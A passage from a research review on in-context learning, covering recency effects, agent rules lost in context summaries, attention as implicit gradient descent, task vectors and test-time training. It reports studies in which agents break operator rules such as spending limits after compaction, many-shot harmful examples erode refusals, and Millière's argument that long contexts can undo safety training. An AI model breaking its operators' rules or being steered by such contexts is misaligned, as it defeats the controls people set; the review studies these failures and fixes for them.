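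*Overcoming State Inertia* (Liao, 2025) examines the same tendency in conversation. If a user said ten turns ago that they love spicy food but now mentions a stomach ache, the model should act on the newer fact. In one test, a history of 16,000 tokens repeated an outdated value many times before the update. The original model kept using the old value, but a version Liao trained to favor recent statements did not.

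The new instruction was at the end of the context, and the old values were further back. Age alone therefore doesn't make text lose its influence, even though rules can fade over a run. Liao describes the failure as dilution, in which many old tokens outweigh a few new ones. It could equally be imitation of a repeated pattern, and the test can't separate the two. Recent text can also outweigh a larger amount of older text, as when a single refusal at the end of a many-shot context outweighed dozens of harmful examples in Llama 3.1 8B.

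Liao's remedy combines training with a change to the attention scores. The score drops by 0.0625 for every turn that separates two tokens, so after 16 turns the attention weight is 37 percent of what it would have been relative to the current turn. The system prompt is exempt so that the model does not discount its standing rules. On long conversations with a 3.8-billion-parameter model, a judge preferred the new version's replies to the original's 55 percent of the time, or 59 percent when the discount also depended on how closely the new message matched earlier ones. Instructing the original model to prioritize the latest instruction did not help, as the judge then preferred its replies only 44 percent of the time. Liao tested only models of 3.8 and 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may well handle such updates better.

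### Rules lost in a summary

Long agent runs eventually fill the context window or become too expensive. The usual solution is compaction, in which a language model replaces the older part of the history with a summary. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested what happens to a rule when a summary replaces the text that contains it.

Each test gave an agent a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, followed by a series of ordinary tasks and finally a request that would break the rule. A program checked the agent's action. Chen ran nine such tests on each of seven models, three times per condition. With the full history in the context, no model broke a rule. After compaction, the models broke the rules in 30 percent of runs, compared with 47 percent when they had never received any rule.

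The loss of the rule accounts for nearly all of this. Three judge models checked 81 of the summaries for the rule. Agents obeyed it in all 18 cases where it had survived and broke it in 40 percent of the 63 where it had not. Chen also tested GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, by removing the rule from a summary by hand. The violation rate was 60 percent without the rule and zero once it was restored to the same summary. The model also obeyed the rule throughout an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens, so length was not the cause here, although that history is too short to show much about dilution in longer runs.

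Violation rates after compaction ranged from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5. To find out whether the difference came from the agents or their summaries, Chen had three models act on one another's summaries. The table gives violation rates, each based on 15 runs.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
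| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM had seemed reliable because its own summaries retained the rules. When given another model's summaries, it broke the rules about half the time. Testing the agent alone would miss this, because its safety can depend on which model wrote the summary.

Shorter summaries omitted rules more often. When Chen cut the allowed length from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88 to 23 percent, and violations rose from 7 to 28 percent. Compaction raised violations of company policies, such as a spending limit, by 50 percentage points, but raised violations of rules against plainly dangerous acts, such as deleting a production database, by only 6. Models tend to refuse the dangerous acts even without the rule because post-training built that tendency into their weights, whereas a spending limit exists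 only in the context.

This failure is easier to fix than the others. When the rule was in the system prompt, which the software did not compact, violations did not rise. Chen also had the software copy the rules back into the context after each compaction, which took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero in all seven models.

Summaries can also preserve an agent's false beliefs. The software for the *Pokémon* agent summarized the agent's actions every 100 turns and compressed the summaries every 1,000. *Gemini 2.5* reports that false beliefs about the game sometimes spread through the agent's summaries and list of goals, and could take a very long time to clear. The agent spent many hours looking for tea to give to a thirsty guard, although that item exists only in a later remake of the game. A second copy of the model reviewed the agent's play every 25 turns to catch such errors,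 but it read the same context and sometimes caused the agent's fixations itself.

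## Whether reading a context amounts to a weight update

The *Pokémon* agent that hunted for tea behaved much as if someone had trained it on a false fact, although its weights never changed. Several research groups have tried to make this comparison exact by finding a weight change that has the same effect on a model as reading a given context. The match is clearest in small models that predict numbers, where a few lines of arithmetic describe the whole mechanism.

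### Learning a straight line from examples

In 2022, Shivam Garg and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of input-output pairs. In the simplest case, a hidden weight $w$ turns each input $x_i$ into an output $y_i = w x_i$, and the sequence ends with a new input whose output the model must predict. Every sequence has its own random $w$, so memorizing earlier sequences does not help. The trained models did about as well as least squares, the standard statistical method, as Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) recount in *Learning without training*.

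Gradient descent, the method behind nearly all neural network training, can also solve this problem. It starts from some weight and repeatedly moves it a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. With squared error as the loss, a step of size $\eta$ is

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i (w x_i - y_i)^2, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta \sum_i (w x_i - y_i)\,x_i$$

For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), with a starting weight of 0 and a step size of 0.1, the sum is $(-2)(1) + (-4)(2) = -10$. The new weight is therefore 1, and the prediction for an input of 3 is 3. The right answer is 6, since the hidden weight is 2. Another step brings the weight to 1.5, and each further step halves the remaining error.

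A single attention layer can also produce the prediction of 3, without updating any weight. The attention has to be linear, which means that the raw scores multiply the values directly, without the usual step that turns them into weights summing to one. Let the new input $x$ be the query, the earlier inputs $x_i$ the keys, and $\eta y_i$ the values. The output is then

$$\sum_i (x\,x_i)(\eta y_i) = (3 \cdot 1)(0.2) + (3 \cdot 2)(0.4) = 0.6 + 2.4 = 3$$

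The two calculations agree because they multiply and add the same numbers in a different order. Gradient descent first adds up the terms $\eta y_i x_i$ to get the new weight and then multiplies it by $x$, while attention multiplies each term by $x$ and then adds up the results.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) prove this for inputs and outputs of any dimension in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. (They average the loss over the examples, so they would need a step size of 0.2 to get the same result here.) In their construction, the layer also subtracts from each example's output what the new weight already predicts. The outputs 2 and 4 become 1 and 2. A second layer that repeats the calculation on these remainders adds 0.5 to the weight, as a second step of gradient descent would.

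This construction shows only that suitable attention weights exist. To see whether training finds them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression tasks, mostly with ten examples per task and ten numbers per input. The layer reached the same loss as one step of gradient descent and made almost identical predictions, even on inputs from a different range than in training. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) cites a proof that, when the inputs are Gaussian, no single linear attention layer can do better than one such step.

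Larger models seem to learn something better than plain gradient descent. In von Oswald and colleagues' deeper models, the layers also corrected for the curvature of the loss, which speeds up the descent. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) report in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that Ekin Akyürek and colleagues found gradient descent only in small models, while larger ones behaved like exact least squares. Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026) describe in *The Alchemy of Thought* another study that found a closer match with Newton's method, which needs far fewer steps than gradient descent. The review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) calls the idea that each layer performs one step of gradient descent "still-debated".

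Whichever algorithm they use, these models infer a weight that was not in their training data. But they do this only for the kind of rule they were trained on, so one could also say that the examples select a rule from an infinite family the models have already learned. The regression results fit both accounts of in-context learning, selection and teaching.

### An exact update for any context

Ordinary attention isn't linear, and language models read more than pairs of numbers. Dherin and colleagues avoid both assumptions by analyzing the feedforward network that follows each attention layer in a transformer. This network processes each token separately, so the context can affect it only through the attention output.

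Let $a$ be the attention output for the current token without the context, $a_C$ the output with it, and $W$ the first weight matrix of the feedforward network. Dherin and colleagues prove that removing the context and adding the following matrix to $W$ leaves the final output unchanged:

$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_C - a)\,a^\top}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

This holds because $a^\top a = \lVert a \rVert^2$, so the new matrix applied to $a$ gives $Wa + W(a_C - a) = W a_C$, which is what the network would have computed with the context present. The added matrix, or patch, is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one and acts only on the part of an input that points along $a$.

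Suppose $W$ is the identity matrix, and the attention output is (1, 0) without the context and (1, 1) with it. The difference is (0, 1), and

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W + \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The patched matrix sends (1, 0) to (1, 1), as the context did, and leaves (0, 1) unchanged. Many other patches would have the same effect on (1, 0), but Dherin and colleagues show that this one has the smallest sum of squared entries.

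Real transformers also add the attention output directly to the output of the feedforward network. The theorem accounts for the context's effect on this second path by adding $a_C - a$ to the network's final bias, a fixed vector added to every output. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to later blocks, to every position in the text and to the usual placement of normalization layers, with a separate patch for each position.

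Many current models have no such bias. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, therefore put the missing part into other parameters and tested the result on Google's Gemma 3. They asked the model for a Mars weather forecast in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot, then generated the forecast again with no context and a new set of parameter patches for each token. With 32-bit arithmetic, every token matched the original. With 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in practice, 87.5 percent matched, and a more numerically stable version of the patch raised this to 100 percent.

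### What the equality leaves out

Fine-tuning produces one new network that handles every input, whereas the theorem's patch depends on the current token. In the example, suppose a second token has the attention output (0, 1) without the context and (2, 1) with it. The first token's patch has no effect on (0, 1), so it fails to reproduce the context's effect on the second token.

A single matrix could work for both tokens, but they would determine it completely. If it maps (1, 0) to (1, 1) and (0, 1) to (2, 1), it must map (1, 1) to (3, 2), even if the context would have a different effect on a token with that attention output. In general, one matrix can fit as many independent vectors as each vector has entries, a few thousand in a typical language model. Beyond that number, a fixed patch can at best be a good approximation.

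The proof also doesn't depend on what the context says or what the model has learned. A patch exists even for a page of gibberish, or for an untrained network with random weights, which can't learn anything from examples. The existence of a patch therefore can't explain why in-context learning works. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge how general the result is, and call the update implicit because the hardware never computes it.

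The theorem still holds if another kind of layer replaces attention. In a regression test, Dherin and colleagues compared attention with a recurrent layer, an older design that reads tokens in order and tends to be worse at in-context learning. With attention, the patch changed less with each added example, while with the recurrent layer it never settled. The way the patch changes may therefore be more informative about learning than its existence.

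Dherin and colleagues also show that, as a context grows token by token, the successive patches follow the form of gradient descent. But any sequence of changes can take that form. If $G_i$ is the change to the weights at step $i$ and $h$ is any step size, the loss

$$L_i(W) = -\frac{1}{h}\,\mathrm{trace}(G_i^\top W)$$

has exactly the gradient needed to produce $G_i$. For example, a single weight that goes from 3 to 5 has taken a step of size 1 on the loss $-2w$. If it then jumps to −40, it has taken another on the loss $45w$. Since the loss can change at every step to fit whatever happened, the description rules nothing out.

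The revised version of the paper states this in a remark. According to the paper, the substantive point is that each change measures how much one more token alters the attention output. With linear attention and suitably chosen weights, these changes add up to a step of gradient descent on the squared error of the examples, which recovers von Oswald and colleagues' result. For ordinary attention, the paper offers no such proof and uses an experiment instead.

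The researchers took a transformer trained on linear regression and computed its patch after each additional example. Separately, they fine-tuned the feedforward weights on the same examples by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example or small batch. The error on new inputs fell in much the same way under both procedures, and the two changes to the weights pointed in similar directions. This is better evidence than the theorem, because fine-tuning follows a loss that the researchers fixed in advance. However, it comes from small models trained only on this kind of task, not from language models.

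### Tests on language models

Shen and colleagues object to drawing conclusions about language models from such experiments. A regression transformer trains only on sequences of examples, whereas a language model trains on ordinary text and learns to use examples along the way. They distinguish the claim that some transformer weights can carry out gradient descent from the claim that pretrained language models do so. Most of the evidence supports only the first, weaker claim.

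Shen and colleagues' strongest argument is that a language model's predictions change when the examples in its context are shuffled, whereas gradient descent on a whole set of examples adds up their contributions, so order makes no difference. They tested LLaMA 7B on news classification with eight examples in ten different orders. The model's output probabilities varied more across orders when it read the examples in context than when it was fine-tuned on them, even with versions of gradient descent that depend on order.

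They also fine-tuned LLaMA on one to eight examples and compared its ten most likely next tokens with those it predicted when the examples were in its context instead. These overlapped less than the predictions from two runs with the same examples in a different order. Fine-tuning only one layer's value matrix, where von Oswald and colleagues' construction would place the update, didn't raise the overlap to that level.

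This comparison is less decisive than it looks because the fine-tuned models were inaccurate. Accuracy was 42 percent after 200 passes over eight news examples, and reaching 69 percent took 512 examples. Models that differ so much in accuracy will produce different outputs whatever the mechanism. The experiment shows that a context doesn't act like heavy fine-tuning on a handful of examples, but it may still act like a lighter update.

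They also argue that the construction needs key and query matrices in which more than 99.99 percent of the entries are zero, while LLaMA's have far fewer zeros. This argument seems weak because, as von Oswald and colleagues point out, only certain products of the matrices have to match the construction, and many matrices without zeros have the same products.

Damai Dai and colleagues had reported that, in real language models, examples in the context and fine-tuning on the same examples changed attention outputs in similar directions. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison on a model with 1.3 billion parameters and on an untrained version of it. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Averaged over five datasets, it was about 0.09 for both the trained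 and untrained models. An untrained model can't learn from its context, so the trained model's matching score isn't evidence of learning.

On a second measure, based on changes in attention scores, the trained model did score higher than the untrained one, 0.22 to 0.15. Both figures are low, but they make the result less one-sided than the paper's summary suggests. Dherin and colleagues' comparison with fine-tuning would also be more convincing with an untrained network as a baseline.

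Deutch and colleagues also point to a structural difference. In fine-tuning, the change to an early layer depends on the output error, passed back through all the later layers. When a model processes a context, an early layer receives nothing from later ones, so it can't be following the ordinary gradient of the whole model. They tried a version of gradient descent in which each layer learns only from its own prediction of the next token. Similarity to in-context learning rose from 0.10 to 0.17 on average over six datasets, which is still far from a match.

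Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) extend the idea to reinforcement learning in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*. They prove that when a prompt lists earlier answers with their scores, attention can weight the answers by score in the same way as REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, though the match is exact only under simplifying conditions. In tests on several language models, attention to an answer rose with its score, and the outputs shifted toward the high-scoring answers. A model that had simply learned what scores mean would probably do the same, so these results are weak evidence for any particular algorithm.

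### Copying and correcting

A rival account explains much in-context learning as copying. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues linked it to induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated patterns. Suppose a story introduces a character called Vela Marsh, and the name "Vela" comes up again 3,000 tokens later. The prediction takes two steps:

1. In an early layer, one attention head adds to each token's vector a record of the token before it. The vector for "Marsh" now contains the information that "Vela" preceded it.
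2. In a later layer, the induction head at the new "Vela" searches for tokens with "Vela" in that record. It finds "Marsh" and makes it more likely as the next token.

This works for names that appear nowhere in the training data, so the model picks up something new without anything that resembles training.

Copying and gradient descent are closely related, however. Each input in the regression formula can be replaced by a vector with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, set to 1 for the input's own token and 0 for all others. The product of two such vectors is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The formula then adds up whatever followed earlier occurrences of the current token, which is what an induction head does. Von Oswald and colleagues draw the same parallel and suggest that induction heads are a special case of learning by gradient descent.

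One could equally describe a single step of gradient descent from zero as a kind of lookup. The two differ only from the second step on, because gradient descent then works on the remaining errors. In the regression example, the outputs 2 and 4 count only as 1 and 2 in the second step. Lookup would count them in full again, however well the other examples already predicted them. An experiment to distinguish the two accounts must test whether surprising examples have more influence than expected ones.

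Linguists' work on structural priming offers a test of whether reading a context amounts to a weight update. People who have just read "The girl gave the ball to the boy" are more likely to use the same sentence structure, and the effect is stronger if the structure is unusual for the verb. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) reports the same pattern in language models. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) explains that surprise should not affect the strength of a brief trace of the last sentence, but a learner that corrects its errors should change more after a surprise. According to Narnoli and Surdeanu, Zhou and colleagues interpreted such results in 2025 as a sign of error-driven learning like gradient descent. The results are evidence against pure copying, but they don't show that the learning is gradient descent, since a Bayesian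 reader also learns more from surprising evidence.

Narnoli and Surdeanu made a more direct comparison on text classification. They gave up to 30 examples to GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 7B, and gave the same examples to a simple nearest-neighbor classifier and to logistic regression, which learns by a procedure like gradient descent. The language models' answers agreed slightly more often with the nearest-neighbor classifier's, which fits the earlier evidence that models classify by looking up similar cases.

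But this test can barely separate the two. Each prompt already contained the examples most similar to its test question, and the nearest-neighbor method counted them equally, so it just returned the most common label in the prompt. Agreement with it may show only that the language models favored that label. On movie reviews with ten examples, both classifiers scored 72 to 73 percent and the language models scored 90 to 93 percent. Most of what the models did there came from pretraining, not from the examples.

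### Task vectors and fixed patches

If a model uses examples mainly to identify the task, their effect might fit into a single vector. Roee Hendel and colleagues found such task vectors in 2023. They recorded a model's hidden state after it had processed a set of examples, then inserted that state while the model processed a new input without examples. The model then tended to perform the task. Eric Todd and colleagues built similar vectors, called function vectors, from the outputs of a small number of attention heads. According to *When Context Sticks* (2026), Yin and Steinhardt later found that larger models depend mainly on these heads when they learn from a few examples. Induction heads may matter more as a stage in training.

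Task vectors are compatible with the weight-update account, because adding the same vector at every input is equivalent to changing a bias, and Dherin and colleagues' patch for real transformers includes a bias change. It remains open whether a fixed vector is enough. The effect may also need a matrix, which can change different inputs in different ways.

Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) tested fixed patches with both parts in *Transmuting prompts into weights*. They computed the exact patches for a range of inputs, then found the single vector and matrix closest to all of them, which they call a thought patch. With this patch in place of its instructions, Gemma 3 1B still added and multiplied short lists of numbers perfectly. Its accuracy fell from 97 to 93 percent on translating French words and from 79 to 48 percent on naming the capitals of countries.

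They also tried to store new information in a patch. The model looked up every entry correctly when an invented 32-entry dictionary was in the context, and 91 percent of entries with the patch alone. A patch can therefore hold facts the model never saw in training, as well as point to a familiar task. However, accuracy fell sharply when the questions were worded differently from the text used to compute the patch.

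In *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples*, Woo, Shin and Hwang (2026) present a newer method that works better. It patches the attention layers themselves. They run the model on many questions with and without a fixed set of examples in front, record how the examples change each attention layer's output, and fit a matrix and a bias that predict this change from the output without examples. They then add both to the model's weights. The table gives average accuracy on 12 classification benchmarks, in percent.

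| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen3.5 0.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 73.5 | 82.2 | 61.0 |
| Examples in the context | 78.6 | 87.9 | 68.5 |
| Fixed attention patch | 80.7 | 87.3 | 70.4 |
| Thought patch | 70.8 | 84.7 | 56.2 |
| Task vector | 71.3 | 81.5 | 66.0 |
| Function vector | 73.5 | 85.0 | 56.9 |

In two of the three models, the fixed patch did better than the examples it was meant to replace, possibly because it was fitted to questions with their correct answers and so could reflect more labeled data than the context contained. The comparison with task vectors is more informative. In Llama and Gemma, a task vector left the model slightly worse than no examples at all, and Woo and colleagues found that most of their patch's benefit came from the matrix, not the bias. In these tests, then, examples both set the model to a particular task and change how it treats one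 input compared with another.

These results weaken the objection that no single updated network exists. Within one narrow task, the exact patches for different inputs are evidently similar enough for one fixed change to replace them. A long conversation is a harder case because it can affect answers on any subject, while each fixed change was fitted to a single task.

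## Whether in-context learning is training during deployment

For a single narrow task, a fixed change to the weights can replace a set of examples. Whether reading a long context amounts to training in a broader sense depends on how its effects compare with those of training. The table compares the cases from earlier sections.

| Content of the context | Amount that had an effect | Shape of the change | How far it spread | What resisted it |
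|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled examples of a harmless task | tens to thousands | fast gain, then a slower one or a plateau | new inputs for the same task | labels that contradict the usual meaning of words |
| An assistant complying with harmful requests | dozens to hundreds of examples | power law in the negative log-probability | new harmful requests | a refusal or warning near the end; newer post-training |
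| Harmless facts about one person | about 6 to 32 | S-curve | the person's identity and opinions | obscure people; lists that point to nobody |
| Bad advice or false statements | 2 to 16 examples | a rise, in some models followed by a fall | unrelated questions | the same text presented as documents; most model families |
| Talk about feelings or the nature of AI | up to 15 turns | gradual, partly reversible drift | tone and persona | practical tasks; a cap on activations |
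| An agent's own history | 5 to 25 turns, or one summary | slow fading, or sudden loss | particular rules and habits | repeating the rule |

The amount of text needed to change a model's behavior depends heavily on what the model already knows. A few facts were enough to make a model adopt the persona of a famous person whom pretraining text describes at length, but Llama 3.1 8B needed many more examples to learn new names for three familiar categories. How far a change spreads depends on what the text is evidence of. Reckless advice like that in the prompts of Afonin and colleagues can affect answers on other subjects because it is evidence about the adviser, while labeled bank questions are evidence about only one task.

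A warning, a label or a change of subject often stopped or reversed the effect of a context. Contrary text can also reverse much of the effect of light fine-tuning, as it did for the Hitler persona in GPT-4.1.

### Five features of training

Pretraining is the standard example of unsupervised training. Another process would need to share five features with it to deserve the name:

1. It uses data without labels.
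2. It makes the model better at predicting that data.
3. It changes the model's later behavior.
4. What the model learns carries over to inputs outside the data.
5. The change lasts.

In-context learning has the first feature because the context is plain text. Even in a list of movie reviews marked "positive" or "negative", the labels are just more tokens for the model to predict, and nobody grades its predictions.

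In-context learning also has the second feature. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth's *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* obtained a whole learning curve from a single pass through a list of examples, because the model predicts each label based only on the examples before it. On movie reviews, the accuracy of Falcon models soon leveled off, but the probability they gave to the correct labels kept rising.

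The improvement doesn't require examples of a task. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) had small models continue passages from books, then measured how well Qwen3 8B predicted the combined text. Qwen's loss jumped where the machine-written part began, then gradually fell, probably because the model was adapting to an unfamiliar style.

The cases in the table are evidence for the third feature. The fourth and fifth are less clear.

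### Reading facts and fine-tuning on them

Language models fine-tuned on a statement such as "B's mother is A" often can't identify A's son, although they do so easily when the statement is in their context. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) studied this difference in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of invented facts or placed the facts in its context. For the largest datasets, the context held only an eighth of the documents, because the model performed worse with more.

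One dataset described fictional celebrities. For some of them, the name always came before the description, and the test asked the model to pick the name that matched one of these descriptions from four options. The model was nearly always right when the facts were in its context and nearly always wrong after fine-tuning. Guessing would have scored 25 percent, so ignorance alone can't explain a score near zero. The other celebrities appeared in both orders, and the fine-tuned model preferred their names because it had learned to produce them after a description. This bias greatly lowers the score on this test, so it explains part of the gap between in-context learning and fine-tuning.

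The other tests avoid this problem, and the advantage of reading was still there:

- Reversed comparisons. From "femp are more dangerous than glon", the model had to infer that glon are less dangerous than femp. Reading had a smaller but noticeable advantage.
- Syllogisms. If all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, then all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning did better than chance, and reading did much better.
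- A system of 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real ones so that pretraining could not help. Reading was moderately better at reversals and syllogisms. It was hardly better for categories about which the data gave only one fact, and both methods did poorly there.

A likely reason is that a model can connect two facts when both are in its context. Fine-tuning makes each sentence more probable as written, but it does not require the model to work out what two sentences imply together. Lampinen and colleagues tested only one model, and they note that nonsense words may have interfered with its reasoning.

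In-context learning doesn't always generalize better than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it misbehave on unrelated questions, while putting the same kind of code in its context did not, though the format may partly explain the difference. In-context learning seems to generalize better to the logical consequences of facts, but there is less reason to expect this for character traits.

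### Structure that models pick up and then fail to use

A model can also learn something from its context without being able to apply it. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with three sizes of Gemma 3 and with OLMo 2 13B in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. They assigned common, unrelated words to the positions of a grid and gave the models a long random walk across it, in which each word was a grid neighbor of the one before.

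The words' usual meanings did not help predict the walk. As the walk went on, the models' internal vectors for words that were neighbors on the grid moved closer together, until distances between the vectors resembled distances on the grid. The models had learned the grid's layout from that context alone.

Lepori and colleagues then tested whether the models could use the map. When the walk appeared as the beginning of the model's own reply, the model reliably continued with a valid neighbor. When the walk was in the user's message and the model had to give the next word in its reply, it often failed. The vectors reflected the grid equally well in both conditions, so the model was failing to use information it had.

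In a harder test, the prompt gave the walk and then up to ten examples of a rule, such as answering with the word two rows down. The models were right about 40 percent of the time on a grid of 16 words and did worse in most other settings. For a rule of one row down, picking a neighbor at random would score about 30 percent. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates instead, some models scored more than 75 percent on the small grid, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. The best reasoning models had some success, perhaps because they can write out their steps, but were still unreliable.

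Random walks are an artificial test, and the detailed results come from models of at most 27 billion parameters. Still, the results fit a pattern in the other cases. A model seems to use what it has learned from a context most readily when it continues the same text. Gemini's tendency to follow bad demonstrations but not bad documents is another example.

### Whether it is learning at all

According to Dherin and colleagues, Reynolds and McDonell argued in 2021 that examples in a context only help a model retrieve abilities it already has from pretraining. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth tested this with private messages between two of the three, which could not have been in any training data. The model had to identify the author of a message after seeing labeled examples. Every model except one small Falcon model did better than chance, and Llama 2 improved with more examples. It may well have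 known in general how to tell authors apart, but it had to learn these two people's styles from the context.

The study nevertheless concludes that in-context learning isn't conventional learning. It defines a conventional learner as an ideal one that would adopt any labeling after enough examples and give all examples equal weight. Models fell short in both respects. With flipped labels, they beat chance but stayed less certain than with normal labels, and further examples eventually stopped narrowing the gap. They learned the arbitrary labels "A" and "B" equally well whichever way the labels were assigned. When the labeling switched after half the examples, the models favored the labeling they had seen last, even though they had read equal numbers of normal and flipped examples.

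Real training also falls short of this ideal, because a model trained by gradient descent on one dataset and then another tends to forget the first. A preference for recent examples therefore does little to distinguish in-context learning from training. The lasting effect of pretraining is a better argument for a difference, but it may partly reflect the short contexts of 2023. Llama 3.1 8B later learned a rotated set of labels when its context had room for more examples.

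More recent work takes intermediate positions. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) accepts that in-context learning fits the mathematical definition of learning but finds that it generalizes poorly to unseen tasks. With many examples, accuracy depended little on the model or prompt style. De Wynter concludes that models deduce patterns from regularities in the prompt, which makes them sensitive to shifts in the inputs, especially when they reason step by step. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu and colleagues (2025) conclude that in-context learning goes beyond memorizing the training corpus but is not an independent symbolic algorithm.

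The results on the fourth feature are mixed. Models extend a pattern to new cases and draw inferences from facts they have read, but they often fail to apply what they have learned to a different kind of task.

### How a temporary change can last

In-context learning lacks the fifth feature by default, because the next conversation starts from the same weights. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares this to long-term memory loss and notes that results from one call are available to the next only if they are included in its prompt.

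Agents often do pass text on in summaries, which can preserve a false belief, as in the *Pokémon* run, or lose a company's rule.

Later training can make the change permanent. Lampinen and colleagues gave a model the whole set of facts, had it write out what followed from each document, and added these inferences to the fine-tuning data. With nothing in its context, the fine-tuned model matched in-context learning on the fictional celebrities and beat it on many of the tests with invented categories.

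This was a deliberate way to improve fine-tuning, and the inferences were mostly useful. But a developer who trains on text that a model wrote late in long conversations would presumably also train in some of the habits those conversations brought out. The experiments with long contexts did not test this.

In-context learning therefore seems to be training during deployment in a qualified sense. Reading a context has much the same effect as unsupervised training while the context lasts. Whether the effect lasts longer depends on what people and software save.

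### Millière's argument

If in-context learning is a kind of training, it may be able to undo earlier training. Millière (2023) argues in *The Alignment Problem in Context* that this makes language models inherently hard to align, meaning that it is hard to keep their behavior within chosen norms.

1. A transformer treats the examples in its context as a small training set, and its layers do something like gradient descent on them.
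2. In-context learning is therefore a virtual form of fine-tuning.
3. Actual fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmful questions and answers can remove nearly all of a model's safety training.
4. Harmful text in a context should have a similar effect, and a longer window has room for more of it.
5. The same ability lets models take on new tasks from a prompt, so developers can't remove it without making the models much less useful.

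Companies sometimes withhold a model's weights so that nobody can fine-tune it for harmful purposes. Millière argues that this gives less protection if a long context can achieve the same result.

The first step of the argument is the weakest. Millière acknowledges that the evidence for it came mostly from toy models, and later comparisons in real language models found little resemblance between in-context learning and ordinary gradient descent. But the conclusion may hold without this step. Millière also cites evidence that fine-tuning changes which task a model infers from its prompt while leaving its older abilities intact. A context that restores the old inference would then restore the old behavior by selecting among behaviors the model already has, without any virtual fine-tuning.

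The fifth step matters more, because it presents a weakness of current models as a permanent dilemma. Later results count against the strongest form of this claim. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B nearly removed the many-shot effect for contexts with a few dozen examples, and the model still learned a new task from its context as well as before. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gave no misaligned answers after eight pieces of bad advice, though the test was small. Within the range these experiments covered, developers have been able to reduce the conflict between flexibility and safety with modest trade-offs, but it may still be real for contexts with thousands of examples, which weren't tested.

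### Weights that change as the model reads

In test-time training, reading a context is training in the literal sense. The system updates the model's weights on the input it is processing, before or while it produces an answer. An early version, dynamic evaluation, simply continued a language model's training on the text it was reading. Tandon and colleagues developed a version for long contexts called TTT-E2E, which works like this:

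1. The model reads 1K tokens (about a thousand) and predicts each one from the text before it. Its attention reaches back only 8K tokens.
2. The system computes the average predictive loss on this batch.
3. It takes one step of gradient descent on the loss. The step changes feedforward layers in the last quarter of the network and leaves the rest alone. Each of these blocks also has a second feedforward layer that never changes, to protect knowledge from pretraining.
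4. The model reads the next batch with the new weights. A context of 128K tokens takes 128 updates.
5. When the model writes, its output also counts. Each time it fills a batch, the system trains the model on it.

If $W_{i-1}$ are the weights before batch $i$, $b$ is the number of tokens in a batch, and $\ell_t$ is the loss on token $t$, the update is

$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{t \in \text{batch } i} \nabla \ell_t(W_{i-1})$$

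Ordinary pretraining looks for weights that predict well as they are, which need not be weights that improve quickly. Tandon and colleagues therefore trained the starting weights $W_0$ for this purpose. They ran the whole procedure on every training sequence of length $T$ and adjusted $W_0$ to lower the loss along the way:

$$\mathcal{L}(W_0) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_i \sum_{t \in \text{batch } i} \ell_t(W_{i-1})$$

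Each $W_{i-1}$ is itself the result of gradient steps, so the calculation requires gradients of gradients. This was tested in a toy model with no attention, which could use only the current token. Updating the model as it read helped only slightly with ordinary starting weights, but when the starting weights were trained for the purpose, the model did almost as well as one with full attention.

The largest model had 3 billion parameters and was trained on 164 billion tokens. On books of 128K tokens, it had a lower predictive loss than a comparable transformer with full attention at every position in the text, and it processed them 2.7 times as fast. But it was very poor at finding a specific item far back in the context. The figures are accuracy at 128K tokens, in percent.

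| Hidden item | Full attention | 8K window, no updates | 8K window with updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey | 99 | 7 | 6 |
| Number | 86 | 5 | 5 |
| Long identification code | 64 | 5 | 3 |

The updates helped the model predict the book but did not help it retrieve such items. Tandon and colleagues intended this tradeoff. Gradient steps compress the text, and a stray number does little to help the model predict what comes next.

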